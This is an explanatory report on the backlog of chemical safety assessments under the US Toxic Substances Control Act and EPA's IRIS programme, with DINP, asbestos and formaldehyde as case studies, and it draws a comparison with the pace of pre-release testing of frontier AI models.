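# Chemical Testing Backlogs under the Toxic Substances Control Act and the Pace of AI Model Assessment

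## What is an assessment backlog, and what happens while a product waits?

An assessment backlog is the set of products that are due for a safety assessment but have not had one. It can build up when a government starts to require assessments after thousands of products are already in use, or when makers release new products faster than assessors can examine them.

Industrial chemicals in the United States have one of the longest-running assessment backlogs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the task of finding and restricting chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk", but left about 62,000 substances on the market without review. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and set deadlines, but few of those substances have had a full evaluation. Artificial intelligence may also develop a backlog, because developers release new models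 in quick succession and examining each one carefully takes time.

How bad a backlog is depends first on how much work a single assessment involves.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a harm that a substance can cause because of its own properties. Risk is the chance that the harm happens to someone, which also depends on exposure, meaning how much of the substance reaches people, by what route and for how long. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* gives the formula "Hazard x Exposure = Risk". Assessors rarely multiply two such numbers in practice, but the formula correctly shows that risk depends on both. A mildly toxic substance that people breathe all day may pose more risk than a very toxic one in a sealed vessel.

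Diisononyl phthalate (DINP) is a useful example because nearly everyone has been near a product that contains it. Manufacturers mix this clear, oily liquid into polyvinyl chloride (PVC, or vinyl) to make the plastic flexible. It is in vinyl flooring, garden hoses, cable jackets, wall coverings and some toys, as well as certain paints and sealants. EPA finished a full evaluation of DINP under TSCA in January 2025.

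### The four steps of a chemical risk assessment

EPA's method has four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. EPA traces them to a 1983 report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government.

In hazard identification, assessors work out what harms the substance can cause. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* explains that controlled studies on people would give the best evidence, but researchers can seldom run them ethically. Assessors therefore usually rely on studies of people who happen to have been exposed and on animal experiments. The human studies of DINP were of limited use because researchers had mostly measured traces of the chemical in single urine samples. The body clears DINP so quickly that one sample may poorly reflect a person's usual intake, so EPA based its numbers on rodent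 studies. According to EPA's *Nontechnical Summary of the TSCA Risk Evaluation for Diisononyl Phthalate (DINP)* (2025), the chemical lowered testosterone in male rodent fetuses and harmed their reproductive development, and high doses could also cause cancer and damage the liver and kidneys.

The dose-response step estimates how much of a chemical causes harm. For long-term exposure, EPA (2025) chose a two-year experiment published by Lington and colleagues in 1997. They fed rats one of three doses of DINP, with 110 animals of each sex at each dose, and fed a control group a diet without it. The males received about 15, 152 or 307 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. At 152, their livers were heavier and showed tissue damage. At 15 there was no harmful effect, so 15 became the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". The true threshold could lie anywhere between those two doses, which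 differ tenfold, and EPA used the lower one to be cautious.

A rat is not a small person, so EPA then scaled the dose for body size, which turned 15 into a human equivalent of 3.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. Next it set a safety margin: a factor of 3 for whatever differences between rats and people the scaling had missed, times a factor of 10 for differences among people, which makes 30. Assessors compare this with the margin of exposure:

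margin of exposure = human equivalent dose ÷ estimated human exposure

A person who takes in 0.035 milligrams per kilogram a day has a margin of 100, well above 30, but at 0.35 milligrams the margin is only 10, which is a warning sign. The margin is 30 at about 0.12 milligrams per kilogram a day, or about 9 milligrams a day for an 80-kilogram adult.

This approach assumes that a chemical does no harm below some dose. EPA often lacks the evidence to assume that for a carcinogen. In those cases, it usually draws a straight line from the lowest reliable data point down to zero, so any dose above zero carries some estimated risk. The estimated cancer risk is the exposure multiplied by the slope of that line.

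Exposure assessment, the third step, looks at how people come into contact with the chemical at home and at work. DINP is not chemically bonded to the plastic around it, so over the years it seeps out and collects in household dust. Small children crawl through the dust and put their hands and toys in their mouths. No one has measured all of this well, so EPA (2025) used a computer model to estimate doses for each age group under low, medium and high assumptions about how people use each product. The highest estimates came from breathing indoor air near products such as carpet backing, vinyl flooring, furniture and older toys.

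Risk characterization combines the other three steps into a conclusion. In January 2025 EPA (2025) announced that DINP presents an unreasonable risk to workers who spray adhesives, sealants, paints and coatings without protection, because spraying can fill the air with DINP mist. These four uses account for about 3 per cent of American production volume. The other 43 uses examined, including vinyl flooring and toys, did not contribute significantly to the risk. DINP's hazard is the same in every use, and nearly all of the difference in risk comes from exposure.

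Such a result depends on judgment as well as measurement. In its August 2024 draft, EPA had also found a significant risk to children under five from dust off vinyl flooring, wallpaper and carpet backing. The final version dropped that finding after the agency decided that the liver damage in the rats was relevant to adults but not to infants and children. EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), listed several choices of this kind in a memo to agency offices: which safety factors to apply, what degree of response counts as harm, which population to worry about most, and what shape of curve to fit. Scientists can disagree in good faith about each of these, and working through the disagreements is part of what makes an assessment slow.

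The evaluation of DINP was slow, taking five years and eight months from request to final evaluation, according to the dates in EPA's *Diisononyl Phthalate (DINP); Risk Evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2025). Three companies requested it through an industry panel in May 2019. EPA granted the request that December, settled the scope of the work in August 2021, sent its hazard documents to outside reviewers in May 2024 and issued the final evaluation in January 2025. Agencies in Canada, Europe and Australia had already assessed the chemical, and the key rat study was more than twenty years old when the work began. Even so, EPA's volume on hazards other than cancer runs to 282 pages.

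The DINP evaluation also left some issues unresolved. TSCA does not cover food packaging or cosmetics, and earlier assessments had found that women and young children get most of their DINP from food. A finding of unreasonable risk also does not restrict a chemical by itself, but it requires EPA to start writing a rule.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

One slow assessment is a nuisance. A long line of them behaves in a way that is easy to underestimate, though the sums are simple. Each year the backlog grows by the number of products that arrive, less the number of assessments that the office completes:

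backlog after *t* years = starting backlog + (arrivals per year − completions per year) × *t*

The wait is roughly the backlog divided by the completion rate.

A hypothetical office has 100 products waiting and finishes 5 a year, so it has 20 years of work. It receives 20 more products each year, so the backlog grows by 15 a year. After ten years, 250 products are waiting, which is 50 years of work. If the government had doubled the staff at the start, and this had doubled the number of products finished each year, the backlog would still have grown by 10 a year, to 200. The office would then have 20 years of work, the same as when it started.

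| Assessments finished each year | Products waiting after ten years | Years of work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The office must quadruple its output just to keep the backlog from growing, and increase it sixfold to clear the backlog in ten years. If the government waits ten years and then decides to clear the backlog over the next ten, the office must finish 45 assessments a year, nine times its original rate.

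The formula for the wait assumes that the office takes products in order and at a steady pace, but real backlogs are less orderly. An office that takes the most worrying products first may reach those quickly and never reach the rest, which could be sensible. Some products also leave the line because their makers stop selling them, so the backlog shrinks even though no one has learned whether they were safe. The number of products waiting is therefore only a first indication of how much unexamined danger there is.

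Still, the sums leave an office three ways to reduce a backlog. It can hire more people, spend less work on each assessment, or assess fewer products. Spending less work on each assessment has the same effect on the backlog as hiring and may be much cheaper. But quicker assessments can let more mistakes through, and how many are tolerable depends on how serious each kind would be.

### The default while waiting

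Who a backlog harms, and how much, depends on whether the rules allow anyone to sell or use the product before the assessment is finished. Those rules don't depend on how fast the office works.

If products can be sold while they wait for assessment, the harm from delay falls on the public. Suppose that one in ten of the 250 products in the invented case is harmful. People will then go on using 25 harmful products, without anyone knowing which they are, until the office assesses them. Makers lose little by waiting, and a maker who suspects that its product is harmful gains from the delay, so it has a reason to be slow with data.

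If products can't be sold until they are assessed, the burden of delay shifts to the makers and the people who would have used the products. The 25 harmful products do no damage, but the 225 harmless ones are also kept off the market, and some of them may be safer than the older products they would have replaced. Under this rule it is the makers who press for a quick decision, and they have a strong reason to send in good data early.

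TSCA contains both rules. Existing chemicals, those on EPA's inventory of substances in commerce, may stay on sale unless EPA restricts them. Manufacturers must notify EPA of a new chemical before it enters commerce, so that the agency can review it first. Yen and Bowers (2021) noted in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for the Congressional Research Service, that EPA had restricted few of the chemicals reported to be in commerce before 1976.

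DINP fell under the first rule, and companies made or imported at least 150 million pounds of it in 2019. During nearly six years of assessment, workers could keep spraying it without protection, in conditions that EPA later judged unsafe. The opposite rule would have prevented this, but it would also have kept flexible vinyl made with DINP out of floors, cables and hoses for just as long, although those uses turned out not to contribute significantly to the risk. Which outcome is worse is partly a matter of values. The choice of rule matters more the longer an assessment takes, and over a 50-year wait it effectively determines whether the product can be used.

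Some rules fall between banning a product and allowing it without limits while it waits. A government can allow some uses and hold back others, require protective equipment in the meantime, or let sales begin if the assessors have not objected by a set date.

### AI models before release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a pre-release evaluation, testers check such a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the ability to break into computer systems, before the developer releases it. The developer may run the tests or give an outside body early access to run them. After release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the safeguards.

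Outside testing of AI models is largely voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The text was still not public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release. The Trump administration for a time asked American developers not to share new models with the institute, but it has since withdrawn that request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Where testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model before outside testers have finished with it, or without showing it to them at all. This is much closer to TSCA's rule for existing chemicals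 than to its rule for new ones.

People already worry about whether the testers can keep up. In a statement in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge". Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) raises the same concern in its title.

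The United States has had a backlog of this kind in chemicals for fifty years and has tried to shrink it with deadlines, data from the companies and faster tests. What does that experience imply for AI, if new models arrive faster than anyone can finish carefully assessing the last ones?

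## How did the 1976 Act leave 62,000 chemicals on the market unreviewed?

In the early 1970s the US government had no list of the industrial chemicals on sale in the country, and knew little about what most of them did to people. In *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA managers, Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) recall that news reports of cancer-causing chemicals appeared almost every month. Scientists were finding polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which companies had used in electrical transformers for over 40 years, in fish around the country. In Michigan a flame retardant got into animal feed by mistake and poisoned cattle and people. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, turned out to cause a rare liver cancer in workers.

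Separate laws covered drugs, pesticides, food additives, and air and water pollution. A solvent or plasticiser usually fell under none of these laws until it had escaped into a river or the air.

### The bargain over testing

*To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces the first draft of the Toxic Substances Control Act to White House environmental advisers, who wrote it in 1970. That draft was much stricter than the final law and would have required companies to show that a new chemical met EPA's test standards before they could sell it. Commerce Department lawyers removed that requirement before the bill reached Congress, and Senator William Spong restored it in 1971. The chemical makers' trade association objected that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000. The House and Senate passed conflicting versions in two successive Congresses, and the bill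 failed both times.

In July 1975 a scandal revived the bill. Dozens of workers at a Virginia factory had been breathing and touching Kepone, a pesticide that damages the nerves. With some law now likely to pass, industry representatives negotiated the details with Congress and won their main concessions on whether companies had to test chemicals and who would see the results. President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1976. Environmental Law Reporter's *From Microbes to Men* (1976), written soon afterwards, called the scheme "in some respects cumbersome and fragmented" and blamed the close balance of opposing forces in Congress.

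The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) declared it national policy that manufacturers and processors should develop adequate data on their chemicals. For chemicals already on the market, it required them to do so only if EPA first issued a rule.

### The inventory

The Act required EPA to compile the inventory that separates existing chemicals from new ones. EPA hired the Chemical Abstracts Service, which already kept a registry of known compounds, to organise the list, and the first inventory came out in June 1979 with more than 60,000 entries. Each entry identified a substance, but EPA later explained in *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* that it had listed these substances without considering whether they were hazardous.

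Exempting older products from the rules for new ones is usually called "grandfathering". The 1976 Act exempted the substance and not just its original maker, so any company could start producing a listed chemical without notifying EPA.

EPA then had three main powers, in sections 4, 5 and 6 of the Act.

### Section 4: evidence before testing

Section 4 allowed EPA to make companies test a chemical only after EPA found either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. In either case, EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap.

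Creager quotes the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, who called this a catch-22 because EPA needed evidence that a chemical was likely to be harmful before it could demand the tests that would provide such evidence. This describes the risk finding fairly but a little too strongly, since "may present" is a low standard. The exposure finding required no evidence of harm, but EPA often had little information about exposure either.

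Each time EPA wanted companies to test a chemical, it had to write a formal rule, publish its findings, and let companies object in writing and in person. This could take years and cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, counted 130 testing rules in over 30 years. By Creager's figures, EPA required tests on only about 200 existing chemicals between 1976 and 2009, or roughly six a year.

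To hurry EPA along, Congress created a committee of eight officials from different agencies to recommend chemicals for testing. The committee could mark as many as 50 at a time as urgent. EPA then had 12 months to respond, and it could satisfy the law either by starting to write a rule or simply by publishing its reasons for not doing so.

### Section 5: a short look at new chemicals

A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it made a new chemical, and EPA could extend this period by up to another 90 days. The company had to submit any test results it already had, but it generally didn't have to run any tests. If EPA didn't act in time, the company could begin production, and EPA then added the chemical to the inventory as an existing chemical.

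Michael Gough of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, told senators in 1983 that only 17 per cent of notices included results on whether the chemical caused mutations. Most had no toxicity information of any kind. EPA's scientists therefore predicted a new chemical's effects from those of better-known chemicals with similar structures.

EPA could restrict a new chemical because it may present an unreasonable risk, and could rely on data from similar substances. For an existing chemical, it needed to show that the substance itself presented or would present such a risk. EPA could therefore restrict a new chemical while an older one of similar or greater toxicity stayed on sale without limits. EPA worried that people would then assume the older chemical was safer.

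### Section 6 and the asbestos ban

Section 6 let EPA restrict an existing chemical once it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk". EPA's options ranged from a total ban to limits on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping, but it had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. It also had to hold a hearing and consider the chemical's benefits, available substitutes and the economic effects. If a company sued, EPA needed "substantial evidence" for its rule, a stricter standard than courts apply to most agency rules.

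EPA began well, banning chlorofluorocarbons as aerosol propellants in 1978 and new production of PCBs in 1979. It then chose asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, as its test case. The choice seemed safe because by the 1960s scientists widely agreed that asbestos caused lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos, and issued one in July 1989. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996, starting with products such as flooring and clothing. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future benefits as economists usually do.

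Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic and that EPA could use TSCA to address a danger that spanned many industries, but they objected to how EPA had justified a ban.

Their main complaint concerned the words "least burdensome". EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation under TSCA. It had considered labels and tighter workplace controls, but had not calculated how many lives each would save or at what cost. EPA reasoned that no level of exposure to asbestos was risk-free, so milder measures would not be enough. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. EPA had to start with the mildest option, weigh costs and benefits at each step up, and impose a ban only if every milder option was inadequate.

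The judges were also struck by what the ban would cost for some products. These were EPA's own estimates for the period up to 2000:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
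| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

EPA answered that the ban would save additional lives after 2000 that it had not counted. The court refused to let uncounted benefits serve as a "trump card". It pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA's count ended. The court was criticizing EPA's method, but its point also means that the figures understated the ban's benefits relative to its costs.

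Substitutes were another problem. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent, and the judges called this the most impressive part of its work. But a study EPA had commissioned raised doubts about putting asbestos-free brakes in older cars with brake systems designed for asbestos. EPA had not compared possible road deaths with the cancers it would prevent. It had also failed to evaluate the risks of PVC pipe, a likely replacement for asbestos pipe, although the vinyl chloride in PVC causes cancer.

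Finally, EPA had changed its calculations after the hearings closed, so the companies never had a chance to challenge them. It filled gaps in its exposure data with measurements from similar jobs, and these accounted for almost 80 per cent of the estimated benefits for gaskets.

The court sent the rule back to EPA for more work. It left in place only the bans on new uses and on products that companies were no longer making or importing when EPA issued the rule.

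### What EPA did after the ruling

EPA did not appeal or redo the analysis. It never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the old section 6, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023). Auer and colleagues write that EPA's leaders and lawyers thought the analysis the court wanted might make it impossible to regulate existing chemicals at all.

EPA looked for ways around section 6. It would encourage a manufacturer to give up a chemical voluntarily, then issue a "significant new use" rule requiring any company that wanted to bring the chemical back to notify EPA first. After the American manufacturer of PFOS, a persistent chemical in stain repellents, agreed to stop production, EPA used this approach to strictly limit about 270 related substances. The approach worked well when a manufacturer was willing to stop, but EPA had few ways to compel one that wasn't. In 2021, Yen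 and Bowers listed only eight chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had restricted under the Act, two of them after the 2016 reform.

Many people in Congress and at EPA concluded that if ten years of work could not justify a ban on asbestos, the law was hopeless. Rothschild went through EPA's internal records and found that nearly seven of those years had been spent on things other than scientific work. From 1981 to 1983, under President Reagan's first appointees, EPA tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. In 1984 it was ready to propose two rules, but the White House budget office, which the asbestos industry had lobbied, blocked them for nearly two years. Hearings, comments and revisions, including nine days of cross-examination, then took almost three more years.

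Rothschild also found that EPA officials had resisted putting numbers and money values on the ban's health benefits. She argues that the ban could have passed a cost-benefit test if they had used the information they already had. The ruling gives her some support, since the judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes had EPA's figures been the only dispute. But better figures for the ban would not have been enough, because the court also wanted EPA to estimate the costs of milder alternatives. EPA would have had to do the same for every other chemical it hoped to ban.

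### The quick cancer screens

EPA could have gathered some evidence about thousands of chemicals without banning any of them. In the 1970s Bruce Ames, a scientist at Berkeley, developed a test in which researchers expose *Salmonella* bacteria to a chemical and look for mutations. Chemicals that cause these mutations by damaging DNA often cause cancer. Gough put the price of the simplest bacterial test at $1,000 to $2,000, about a hundredth of the industry's figure for animal testing. At $2,000 each, screening all 62,000 chemicals would have cost about $124 million.

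Supporters of TSCA had cited the Ames test in arguing for the law, because it made screening on this scale realistic. Chemical companies were already running the test on their own potential products. Environmental Law Reporter predicted that manufacturers would often submit Ames results with their notices for new chemicals.

According to Creager, the final Act did not make any particular test compulsory. In 1979 EPA proposed to decide case by case which results a company should supply with its notice, and to reject incomplete notices. Etcyl Blair of Dow Chemical, speaking for the trade association, told a House hearing that the Act did not require manufacturers to perform specific tests. In 1982, under Reagan, EPA gave up trying to standardise the data and reduced its test protocols to informal guidelines.

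The Act also gave companies a reason to avoid even a cheap test. They had to give EPA any results they had, and a positive Ames test might be enough for the agency to demand much more expensive studies. Gough told the senators he did not think cost explained the missing results.

This kind of screening became routine in the drug industry, where companies have to show that a product is safe before they can sell it. Creager cites a study in which 7 per cent of marketed drugs tested positive for causing mutations, compared with 20 per cent of commercial chemicals. The study attributed the difference to early screening, but drugs and industrial chemicals differ in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

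The Ames test could have helped EPA decide which of the 62,000 chemicals to look at first. It would not have replaced a full assessment, because it detects damage to DNA and would have missed the hormonal effects that EPA later found in DINP.

### How much information was missing

The National Research Council's 1984 report *Toxicity Testing* took a random sample from about 65,000 substances, including drugs and pesticides as well as industrial chemicals, and examined 100 of those sampled in detail. From these it estimated that 78 per cent of the industrial chemicals produced in volumes above a million pounds a year lacked even minimal toxicity information.

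The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, took its own sample of 100 high-volume chemicals in 1997. It concluded that more than 70 per cent of the roughly 3,000 top-selling chemicals had no basic toxicity tests that the public could find. Sceptical officials and companies did their own counts, which Creager reports put the share at more than 90 per cent. EPA's count, published in 1998, covered nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. Only 7 per cent had public results for all six basic kinds of test, and 43 per cent had none.

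The 1997 and 1998 surveys counted only public data. Companies may have known more, since they marked much of what they sent to EPA as confidential. Creager notes that an outsider cannot easily tell whether a missing study was never done or just not released. Either way, the public could not check whether these chemicals were safe.

In 1998 EPA responded with the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked companies to volunteer a basic set of test data for each of these chemicals. Companies eventually signed up for more than 2,200 of them, about ten times as many as EPA had reached with test rules in three decades. According to Auer and colleagues, EPA then wrote test rules for some of the chemicals that no company had volunteered to cover. But the programme was never finished, and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had helped to launch it, called its final report card *High Hopes, Low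 Marks* (2007). The data also covered hazard but included little on exposure, so EPA would still have had to do most of a risk assessment.

### Does the number 62,000 exaggerate the problem?

Bergeson and Engler, whose law firm advises chemical companies, argue that the 1976 Act did not approve the old chemicals. Grandfathering meant that the Act covered them but EPA had not reviewed them. EPA could still restrict them, and companies had to report any new evidence of substantial risk. Bergeson and Engler think people mistook grandfathering for approval, and that manufacturers built processes and supply chains on that assumption. The two are right about the law, but in practice an unreviewed chemical could stay on sale just as an approved one could.

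The 62,000 figure also includes many chemicals that hardly anyone encounters. EPA once estimated that only about 15,000 of the 70,000 substances then on the inventory were in commerce. The roughly 3,000 high-volume chemicals might be a fairer measure of the backlog, although a chemical made in small amounts can still matter if it ends up in toys or clothing. That backlog would be about 20 times smaller, but at six chemicals a year, EPA would still have needed 500 years just to order tests on all 3,000.

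### Burden of proof, duty and resources

EPA had so little data because makers of existing industrial chemicals, unlike makers of drugs and pesticides, did not have to supply test results before they could sell. The European Union's REACH regulation later shifted the burden of proof to companies.

But EPA did not use all the power it had. It could have required tests based on exposure alone, or written a single test rule for a whole category of chemicals. After 1991 it could have tried again on asbestos. The Act did not force it to do any of this, because it set no schedule for reviewing existing chemicals. EPA had to act if it found an unreasonable risk, but it did not have to look for one. EPA did more when Congress singled out a substance. The Act itself named PCBs, and EPA issued several rules on lead paint after Congress told it to in 1992. The 2016 reform added duties and deadlines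 for existing chemicals in general. Deadlines do not guarantee action, though. Rothschild cites research showing that EPA often missed them in the Reagan years while the White House held up its rules.

EPA was also short of staff and money. In the late 1970s it was still building the inventory and setting up the review of new chemicals. It did not have the laboratories to test thousands of old ones itself. A larger budget would have helped but not solved the problem, because the law made each step too expensive. An Ames test cost a company at most $2,000, while a rule to require one could cost EPA a hundred times as much. Even if EPA had doubled its output of test rules, the high-volume chemicals alone would have taken 250 years.

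## Why did EPA's IRIS assessments take so long?

EPA was also slow with chemicals that scientists had studied for decades, so missing test data can't fully explain its backlogs. It assessed many of these chemicals through the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which it created in 1985 to give all its offices the same toxicity estimates. IRIS was separate from TSCA risk evaluations, such as that of DINP. It covered only hazard identification and dose-response, and other EPA staff did the remaining steps of a risk assessment.

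### What an assessment produced

An IRIS assessment described the harms a chemical could do and, if the data were good enough, quantified the risks. For harms other than cancer, the main estimate was a reference dose, the daily amount a person could probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The equivalent for air was a reference concentration. For cancer, EPA estimated how much the risk rose with each unit of exposure.

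The National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023) gives an example. In 1989 EPA estimated that each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of air adds 0.000013 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. For someone who breathes 10 micrograms per cubic metre all their life, the added risk is:

10 × 0.000013 = 0.00013, or 13 in 100,000

EPA's offices used such numbers to set limits on air pollution and drinking water contamination, and to decide how thoroughly to clean up hazardous waste sites. State governments and foreign regulators relied on them too. If IRIS had no number for a chemical, state regulators had no agreed starting point for a limit. By 2020 some states had begun to work out their own numbers, which often differed from EPA's and from one another, according to *Chemical Assessments* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits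 federal programmes for Congress.

### How the process grew

For the first ten years, staff in EPA's regulatory offices wrote short summaries and agency workgroups agreed on them. According to Fotouhi's memo, EPA moved the work to its research office in 1996 and added public comment and review by outside experts. In 2004 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began to coordinate reviews by other federal agencies. OMB soon required EPA to send it every draft twice, before and after the outside experts reviewed the draft.

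GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008) describes the stages of an IRIS assessment. An EPA office, another agency or a member of the public nominated a chemical. EPA chose from the nominations, announced its choice and asked for relevant studies. A scientist called the chemical manager searched the literature and wrote a draft, and a few colleagues commented on it. A committee of 18 senior EPA scientists then reviewed the draft, followed by OMB and any agencies that OMB thought had an interest. Outside experts then reviewed it, and the public could comment. After revisions, the committee and OMB each reviewed it again. EPA's managers then approved the assessment and posted it online.

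Naphthalene, an ingredient of jet fuel and mothballs, went through most of these stages and then returned to the start. EPA began to assess its cancer risk in 2002 and had a draft ready for outside experts by 2004. The draft would have reclassified naphthalene from a "possible" to a "likely" human carcinogen. Jet fuel had contaminated many military bases, so this change could have exposed the Defense Department to large cleanup costs. The department and OMB suggested that EPA suspend the assessment until researchers had reduced the uncertainties.

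EPA went ahead with the outside review, but OMB then made it convene a second panel to recommend quick extra tests. The panel concluded in April 2005 that no one could do the proposed research quickly, and OMB still objected. By the time EPA decided to proceed, in September 2006, its 1998 assessment of naphthalene's other harms was also out of date, so it added those harms to the new assessment. EPA was drafting again in 2008, six years into the work, and suspended the assessment in 2018.

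EPA took back control of the IRIS process in May 2009. Under the new rules, it managed other agencies' reviews itself and published their written comments. It also dropped a year-old rule that let those agencies halt an assessment while they did more research. EPA expected a standard assessment to take about two years, but GAO's *EPA Chemical Assessments* (2009) estimated closer to three, because EPA had left out the time for gathering studies.

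### How many assessments EPA finished

Between 2000 and 2007 EPA gave the programme many more staff, and its output fell:

| Fiscal year | IRIS staff (full-time equivalents) | Assessments finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8 | 5 |
| 2001 | 8 | 7 |
| 2002 | 8 | 3 |
| 2003 | 13 | 11 |
| 2004 | 27 | 4 |
| 2005 | 37 | 4 |
| 2006 | 37 | 2 |
| 2007 | 37 | 2 |

Output per person fell somewhat less than the table suggests, because staff elsewhere in EPA had led many of the earlier assessments. In 2003 EPA estimated that its offices and the states might need 50 assessments a year, but it finished no more than 11 in any of the ten years that GAO examined. EPA had also found that new studies might change or add to 287 of its existing assessments.

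In December 2007, EPA had 70 assessments under way. It had been working on 48 of them for more than five years, including 12 for more than nine. Eighteen months later, GAO found that 58 of the same 70 had taken more than five years, including 31 that had taken more than nine.

EPA once added chemicals to IRIS much faster. The database covered more than 540 chemicals by 2008, but EPA had finished only 38 assessments since 2000, so it must have added about 500 chemicals in the first 15 years, or more than 30 a year. Those early entries had less supporting analysis, because EPA began writing a full review for each chemical only in the mid-1990s.

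People often cite an estimate that IRIS would need 55 years to clear its backlog. It comes from a white paper that the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, published in late 2010. The center's *CPR White Paper Identifies Hundreds of Toxic Chemicals Insufficiently Studied by EPA* counted 255 chemicals that Congress or EPA had listed for regulation and that still needed IRIS assessments. EPA was then finishing nine assessments a year, so those 255 would take about 28 years. The 55 years apparently covers all the assessments that EPA's offices needed for their legal duties, which would be about 500 at that rate. Both estimates assume that EPA would maintain its pace, but *EPA's IRIS Program Still on GAO High Risk List* (Shudtz, 2013) reported that it finished only four assessments in each of the next two fiscal years.

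Progress stopped again in 2018. According to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2019), EPA's leaders told IRIS staff in June not to release anything unless the current head of another EPA office had formally asked for it. In August they surveyed the offices about their needs, and in October they limited each office to three or four chemicals. That month they also told 28 of the roughly 30 IRIS staff to spend a quarter to half of their time on TSCA. In December EPA cut the list of assessments in progress from 22 to 11 without giving a reason. It then published a list of 13, which included two already out for review.

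By August 2020 the list had grown to 15 assessments. None had reached the next public stage since December 2018, and 13 were still at the first of seven stages. EPA had started one of these, on arsenic, in 2003. It had suspended seven other assessments and discontinued eight, including one of DINP. The database then held 571 finished assessments.

### Formaldehyde, 1997 to 2024

Formaldehyde is a strong-smelling gas that seeps out of the glue in plywood and particleboard. It is also in cigarette smoke, and the human body makes small amounts of it. EPA based its 1989 cancer estimate on nasal tumours in rats. It started a new assessment in 1997 because it considered the old one outdated.

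In 2003 and 2004, while EPA was still drafting its formaldehyde assessment, two government research institutes published follow-up studies of about 26,000 and 11,000 workers exposed to the chemical on the job. The results suggested that formaldehyde might cause leukaemia as well as cancer of the upper throat. In the larger study, leukaemia was more common at higher exposures. In November 2004 the chairman of the Senate's environment committee asked EPA to wait for an update of that study, which was supposed to take 18 months at most. EPA agreed and was still waiting more than three years later.

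The delay affected a 2004 EPA rule on air pollution from plywood factories. EPA's air office thought the IRIS number for formaldehyde was too old to use, so it relied on an estimate from an industry-funded institute that put the chemical's potency about 2,400 times lower. Partly because of that estimate, EPA exempted some factories from the rule. A federal court struck the rule down in 2007 because it found that EPA had no legal authority for the exemption, not because of the estimate.

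EPA finally released a draft in June 2010 and asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to review it. The council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011) severely criticized the draft's methods. The draft ran to roughly 1,000 pages but hardly explained how EPA chose studies, judged their quality or weighed them against one another. Other Academies committees had made similar complaints about IRIS for a decade.

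The reviewers were less critical of the evidence itself. EPA did not seem to have missed any important study, and the reviewers agreed that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose and upper throat. They were not persuaded that it causes leukaemia, because inhaled formaldehyde reacts so quickly in the nose that little of it is likely to reach the blood, and no one had shown how it could otherwise damage the bone marrow.

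The reviewers also added a chapter of advice for IRIS as a whole. They wanted EPA to adopt systematic review, in which scientists write down in advance how they will find, select and judge studies, so that others can check each step. Later committees built on this advice. A 2014 committee asked for a staff handbook and a 2018 committee praised the programme's progress, but EPA did not release the handbook for review until 2020. A 2022 committee recommended that EPA publish a final plan of its methods before each assessment.

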